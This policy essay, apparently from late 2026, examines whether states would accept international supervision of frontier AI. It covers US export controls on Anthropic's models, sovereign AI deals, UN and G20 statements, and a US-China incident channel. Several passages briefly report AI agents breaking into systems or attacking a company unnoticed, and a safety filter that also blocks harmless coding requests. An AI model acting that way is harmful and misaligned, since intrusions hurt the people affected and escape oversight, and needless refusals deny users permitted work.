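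On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the country. The department had applied these rules to chips for years, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this their first major use against AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the department's letter gave no details of the danger. The company shut off both models for everyone that day.

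It is hard to judge whether the order was justified. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including a Chinese one, could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

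Foreign governments had no formal way to object. Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, quotes a Commission spokesman who accepted that the models raised serious security concerns but asked Washington not to discriminate against partners. Newman (2026), in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. The Commission had used almost the same words about chips 13 months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before its release, but when the British government asked for an exemption, an unnamed source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

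The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) put the complaint most bluntly: "No warning. No right of appeal. No European veto." The forum represents more than 3,000 AI companies and asked for three times as much public money for European models, so its members stood to gain from the alarm. But its description of the procedure was accurate. The EU had to negotiate with the White House to regain access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

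On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American organisations, while foreign partners kept waiting. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised the US government early access to important new models, cooperation on releases and reports of malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. European users therefore got back a model that Anthropic had changed to satisfy the American government.

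The order broke no obvious duty to these countries, since a state may generally control its own exports. The Carnegie Endowment and Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), which draws on an expert workshop held five days after the order, found that people abroad mainly feared an American "kill switch" and worried much less about the dangerous abilities that had prompted the order.

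### National "sovereign AI" programmes

Many governments were already trying to reduce this dependence. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a package of measures on chips, cloud services, open-source software and energy. The cloud measure would sort services into four levels of sovereignty and keep foreign providers away from the most sensitive work. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, expects it to bring higher costs and weaker technology in the near term. Malaysia has chosen to host data centres for both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba. If one government cuts it off, it can turn to the other country's company, but its citizens' data may become subject to both American and Chinese law.

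Other countries try to become independent by buying from the companies they depend on. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", data centres designed for AI. These keep data at home, but their owners still depend on American chips, and the US government can restrict chip exports. American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European cloud services, which Meinhardt and colleagues interpret as an admission that those services are still subject to American orders.

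Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare such deals to the concessions through which American and British companies controlled Middle Eastern oil in the twentieth century. They acknowledge that the oil was already in the host country, whereas AI companies bring their product with them. This difference puts the buyers of AI in a weaker position. Oil states eventually nationalised their wells and kept pumping, but a government that seized an Nvidia data centre could not count on replacements for its chips.

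States that depend on data centres abroad are also exposed to physical attacks on them. Stauffacher describes how strikes on large data centres in the Gulf during the fighting of June 2026 interrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the war.

### What a vote would be worth

A supervisory body in which the middle-sized state had a vote could leave it freer than this. The body could publish its rules, give notice and hear objections, none of which the Commerce Department did for foreign governments in June. But an agreement that only limited training runs would not oblige the United States to keep supplying models or chips, so the state would answer to the new body and still depend on Washington.

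To gain freedom, a weaker state would also need exporting countries to promise not to cut off supplies to a member that was keeping the rules, except for a short emergency suspension that the supervisory body could end. Under such a clause, the June order might have lasted a week before Washington had to show its evidence. American governments would probably resist, since they regard export controls as a national security matter.

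One state's vote would rarely decide anything. In a body of 193 members that decided by simple majority, it would settle the outcome only if the others split 96 to 96. States would have more influence if they voted together. The 118 countries that had belonged to none of the main initiatives would have a majority, but not the 129 votes needed for two-thirds. The leading AI powers would therefore probably insist on vetoes or weighted votes.

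Even without a veto, the great powers could capture the body, because they would supply most of its experts and much of its intelligence. They could also walk out, and an AI regime without them would be nearly useless, so the other members would hesitate to outvote them on anything important. This is the strongest objection to relying on a vote to protect smaller states. Rules that nobody can waive for one member, such as a ban on passing inspection data to any government, would protect them better.

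Another worry is that supervision would lock in the current ranking of states in AI. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more computing power than the MIRI draft would allow for new ones, and the draft would let their owners keep running them. Under its testing rules, a state would get access to a model it had not trained only if the owner agreed.

But the leaders would be frozen too, and they would give up the most because they train models far above the limit. The middle-sized state is not about to overtake them, and without a limit it might fall further behind. A country with a fast-growing AI industry, such as India, would have more reason to object. A country with no large groups of chips would give up very little at first. Under the MIRI draft, states in the middle would bear the heaviest burden relative to their influence, because they have enough chips to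 need inspectors but not enough to get a seat on the Council.

### What weaker states could get in return

Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject binding rules if the leaders seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He wants a single bargain in which countries accept limits on the most dangerous AI and get access to the rest. He has studied the disappointment over Article IV, and he insists that this access be real, funded and early.

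His first offer is to help adapt open models, whose weights anyone can download, to local languages, farming and health care. He estimates that this would bring most of the benefit to developing countries at a fraction of the cost of training a new model. Several leading Chinese models are open in this sense. Switzerland's Apertus also has open training data and methods, so other countries can study how its makers built it. A weaker state gains a great advantage from using an open model rather than a service like Fable, because no foreign government can take back a copy it already holds.

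This offer would fit badly with the MIRI draft, which also limits further training of existing models. The hospital's month-long job would need an exemption under that draft but could go ahead under Stauffacher's narrower rules. Access would also be limited, because a regime meant to contain the most dangerous models could hardly give away their weights. Weaker states would mostly receive models good enough for hospitals and schools, and would still have to ask for the most capable ones.

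The second offer is shared computing power. Stauffacher suggests regional centres that several countries own together, and public programmes like India's, which gives its researchers and companies access to chips. Donated chips are useless without reliable electricity, network connections and engineers, so he wants development banks to pay for all of these together. A regional centre would still depend on foreign chip makers, and each partner would depend on the country that hosted it.

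Stauffacher also wants funding to help poorer countries take part in making the rules. Many have no AI regulator and cannot afford to keep experts in Geneva, where much of the technical work on standards takes place. Paying for permanent delegates would help them contribute before the text is settled, but it would not give them power over decisions unless the treaty also gave them votes.

Some states could make separate deals. The Carnegie and Stanford memo suggests that the United States could guarantee access to frontier models in return for safety commitments. This would work best for countries with something Washington wants, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy. It is unclear what other countries could offer. Even countries with leverage may be able to use it only once, because their customers will then look for other suppliers. Countries with little to trade would do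 better to bargain as a group, although each would be tempted to accept a private offer.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of technology was too vague for a disappointed member to enforce. An AI treaty could state how much computing time each member would receive and when, and require each member to admit inspectors only after its first instalment had arrived. If the treaty made access to computing time an essential provision, a member could ask for the right to suspend its own duties when deliveries stopped. The leading powers would want the ban on dangerous training runs to remain binding even then. Weaker states could reasonably agree, provided they could still suspend inspections that went beyond checking the ban.

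## What have governments said they would accept?

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers in the UN General Assembly's annual debate raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Many governments now say they would accept common rules for frontier AI, and a smaller group would consider an international body that helps to verify compliance. EU members already let the European Commission judge and penalise AI companies. Beyond that, no government in these debates appears to have offered to let an outside body judge its compliance or take action against it.

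### The call for control

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most ambitious of the joint statements. The first version, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), listed leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government published a version listing 21 countries a day later, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The signers include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

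They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The last request is weaker than it sounds. Agreeing to "explore" something doesn't commit a state to creating it. A body that "enables" verification might only supply methods and instruments, and leave states to check each other. Bringing states together after a model crosses a threshold would not necessarily lead to a ruling. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and sets no thresholds. The middle-sized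 state in the running example could have signed it without promising anything about its national data centre.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signers when the call appeared, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Since the United States and China have most of the relevant compute, the signers were mostly asking for supervision of other countries' models and would give up little themselves. Some signers have accepted intrusive nuclear checks, though. The United Arab Emirates lets the IAEA collect data remotely from its reactors, and South Africa opened its sites to inspectors after dismantling its nuclear weapons. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, justified signing on the grounds that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times'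 *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

### The Security Council debate

Two days after the call, France, as president of the UN Security Council, held the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI puts dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise within more people's reach, which would make it a matter for the Council. This was potentially a large claim because the Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and Russia want controls on AI to stay national, and both have vetoes.

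According to Arab News, President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and that its own Department of Justice would watch it. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". Anews reported that Kratsios also said American legislators would regulate for Americans and other governments should do the same for their own people. On this view, a state protects its sovereignty by making its own AI rules.

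China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position and called for global governance by consensus. According to dpa-AFX, he accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge and said AI should not become a game for the rich. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai.

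Neither proposal offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres. This may reflect bargaining more than principle, because China already admits chemical weapons inspectors. It has less reason to offer access to AI sites while the United States rejects any global regime.

Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that humans must control AI but said each state should decide on the controls for itself. The deputy ambassador also said international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting.

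A body that worked by consensus could not find China or Russia in breach without their agreement. So although China and the United States publicly disagree about whether global governance should exist, neither has offered to accept a finding against itself. The disagreement still matters to middle-sized states, which could at least join the discussion that China proposes.

### National control, with exceptions

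The US government does not consistently follow its principle of national control. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* describes three American positions from the first half of 2026. In February, Kratsios told governments they could become sovereign by buying American technology and running it under their own control. In June, the Commerce Department issued the order that cut off Anthropic's models abroad. Then on 23 June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called digital sovereignty a trap and urged countries to innovate inside trusted coalitions.

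The essay recommends that Washington give its partners some assurance that access will continue, but concedes that the United States would never bind itself to supply a country that became an adversary. A promise with that exception would still be worth having if it stated who decides that a partner has become an adversary and how much notice the partner gets.

The United States also keeps extending its authority over chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The restrictions cover Chinese organisations that rent computing power in data centres outside China, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military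 AI*. If the middle-sized state's data centre used such chips, it might have to turn away Chinese customers under a rule its own parliament never discussed.

At home, the US government wants to see new models before the public does, and it has a voluntary framework for early access. The American objection is therefore specifically to foreign supervision. An American company that dislikes the arrangement can go to Congress or the courts, while a foreign government can only protest.

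### The US-China incident channel

While Trump was rejecting global control, his officials agreed to a narrow form of cooperation with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held a first dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the plan after Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington.

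The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese ministry's account still uses the ordinary term for AI. The American name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

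On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, as well as a direct line for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line, what would count as serious or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

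VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes analysts on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a warning. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts a hospital.

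The two governments would give up almost none of their sovereignty by using the channel, because each would decide what to tell the other and neither would gain access to the other's machines. This also means that neither could use the channel to verify what the other reported. A government could keep quiet about an embarrassing incident. It might also not know about an incident, because companies sometimes miss what their own AI agents have done.

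In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Eight months later they signed their first limits on strategic arms. This precedent is only mildly encouraging for AI, because both agreements came out of talks on limiting strategic arms that had begun in 1969. Washington and Beijing have announced no negotiations on limiting AI.

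The two governments also run the dialogue as part of their trade talks. Senior officials therefore pay attention to it, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer.

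Trump said that some safeguards, "at least on a minimal basis", would be a good thing. Asked by a reporter what this meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on iDNES.cz. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding. Monitoring would be very hard, because an observer who saw a missile launch could not tell whether an officer had weighed the decision or simply approved a machine's recommendation. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden endorsed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, also with no means of checking compliance.

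The chip dispute continued throughout. A new American rule tightening China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* reported that the two sides had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published any result from it by 5 December.

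### France, Britain and the G20

France did not sign the September call, but on 9 November it launched a statement of its own, the Paris Call. The first states to sign were France and five that had signed in September: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies that also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

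Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the findings that are not sensitive. They also agreed to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. Companies could sign this easily because they already answer to national regulators. Élysée's official English text ends its list of urgent priorities with "verification", but the official Canadian version omits the word. This may be a drafting error, but verification is the priority that would matter most to a supervisor.

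Britain's stated goal is the most ambitious and the least detailed. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, according to Stanciuc. The G20 has an advantage over the September call because its members include the United States, China, Russia and India. But it works by consensus and has no permanent staff, so any agreement would need Washington's approval and some other body to check compliance. Britain's AI Security Institute has good evaluators, but it was reportedly among those that lost access to Anthropic's models in June. A British plan that relied on it would need a guarantee of continued access.

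The United States will host the G20's leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December, before Britain's turn as host, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). It has cut sixteen working groups to four tracks and centred the agenda on deregulation, energy and technological innovation (NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). The summit is unlikely to propose an international supervisor, given that agenda and the G20's support in September for principles that favour existing regulators. The most useful outcome for supervision might be a meeting at which Trump and Xi settle how the incident channel will work.

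### The Secretary-General's proposal

On 24 November António Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to verify risks, and a multilateral framework "backed by credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A day earlier in Barbados, he had asked only that states begin discussions. He also said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. Independent oversight would go beyond anything the major powers have offered. A Secretary-General cannot commit any state to it, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December.

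### Companies and the public

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that the heads of three American companies also addressed the Security Council in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that let states verify each other's commitments, and common standards for testing models. The ban would add little to existing law, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids developing such weapons by any means, but verification would add much more because the convention has no inspectors.

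Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common ways to measure what models can do and for fast, accurate reporting of incidents. Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, was attacked by AI agents in July, suggested making companies share complete records of what their agents do. He also called for wider use of open-source AI, which his company hosts. In Xinhua's account, none of the three proposed letting an international body stop a training run.

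The companies have been more cautious in practice than in these speeches. In May, for example, the European Commission was still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer one international standard, which would spare them from meeting different rules in every country.

The public seems more open to international rules than the great powers are. Researchers from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and roughly three-quarters wanted international laws on AI. The result was consistent, but agreeing with a general principle is easy. The researchers did not ask whether people would accept foreign inspectors in a data centre that held their medical records, or a limit on what their own country could build. The survey also came before the incidents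 of 2026, which may have raised support for supervision.

### Who accepts which power

The table sorts these positions by the four powers a supervisor could have.

| Government or group | Common rules | Common monitoring | Common judging | Common action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects global rules; has an unwritten understanding with China on military AI | Incident warnings with China only | Rejects | Rejects, but acts alone through export controls |
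| China | Accepts, by consensus | Incident warnings with the United States; no offer of inspections | No offer | No offer |
| Russia | Each state should set its own controls | No offer | No offer | No offer |
| Signers of the September call | Accept common standards | Would share incident reports and explore a body to enable verification | Would meet when models cross a threshold | No proposal |
| Signers of the Paris Call | Accept a common evaluation framework | Would publish findings that are not sensitive | National authorities | National authorities |
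| Britain | Wants a global agreement, with no published terms | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Incident reporting is the only kind of common monitoring that both the United States and China have accepted, and most of the other governments and companies want it too. It is probably the best place for an international body to start, because a state that reports an incident keeps control of its machines, and the body could gradually learn which governments report honestly.

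The arrangement between Washington and Beijing would leave out everyone else, however. If an American agent broke into the middle-sized state's national data centre and then into a Chinese one, Beijing would get a warning under the channel as described, but the middle-sized state might learn of the break-in from the news. The September signers' plan to share incident reports would cover that state, but American and Chinese companies would not have to contribute unless their governments joined.
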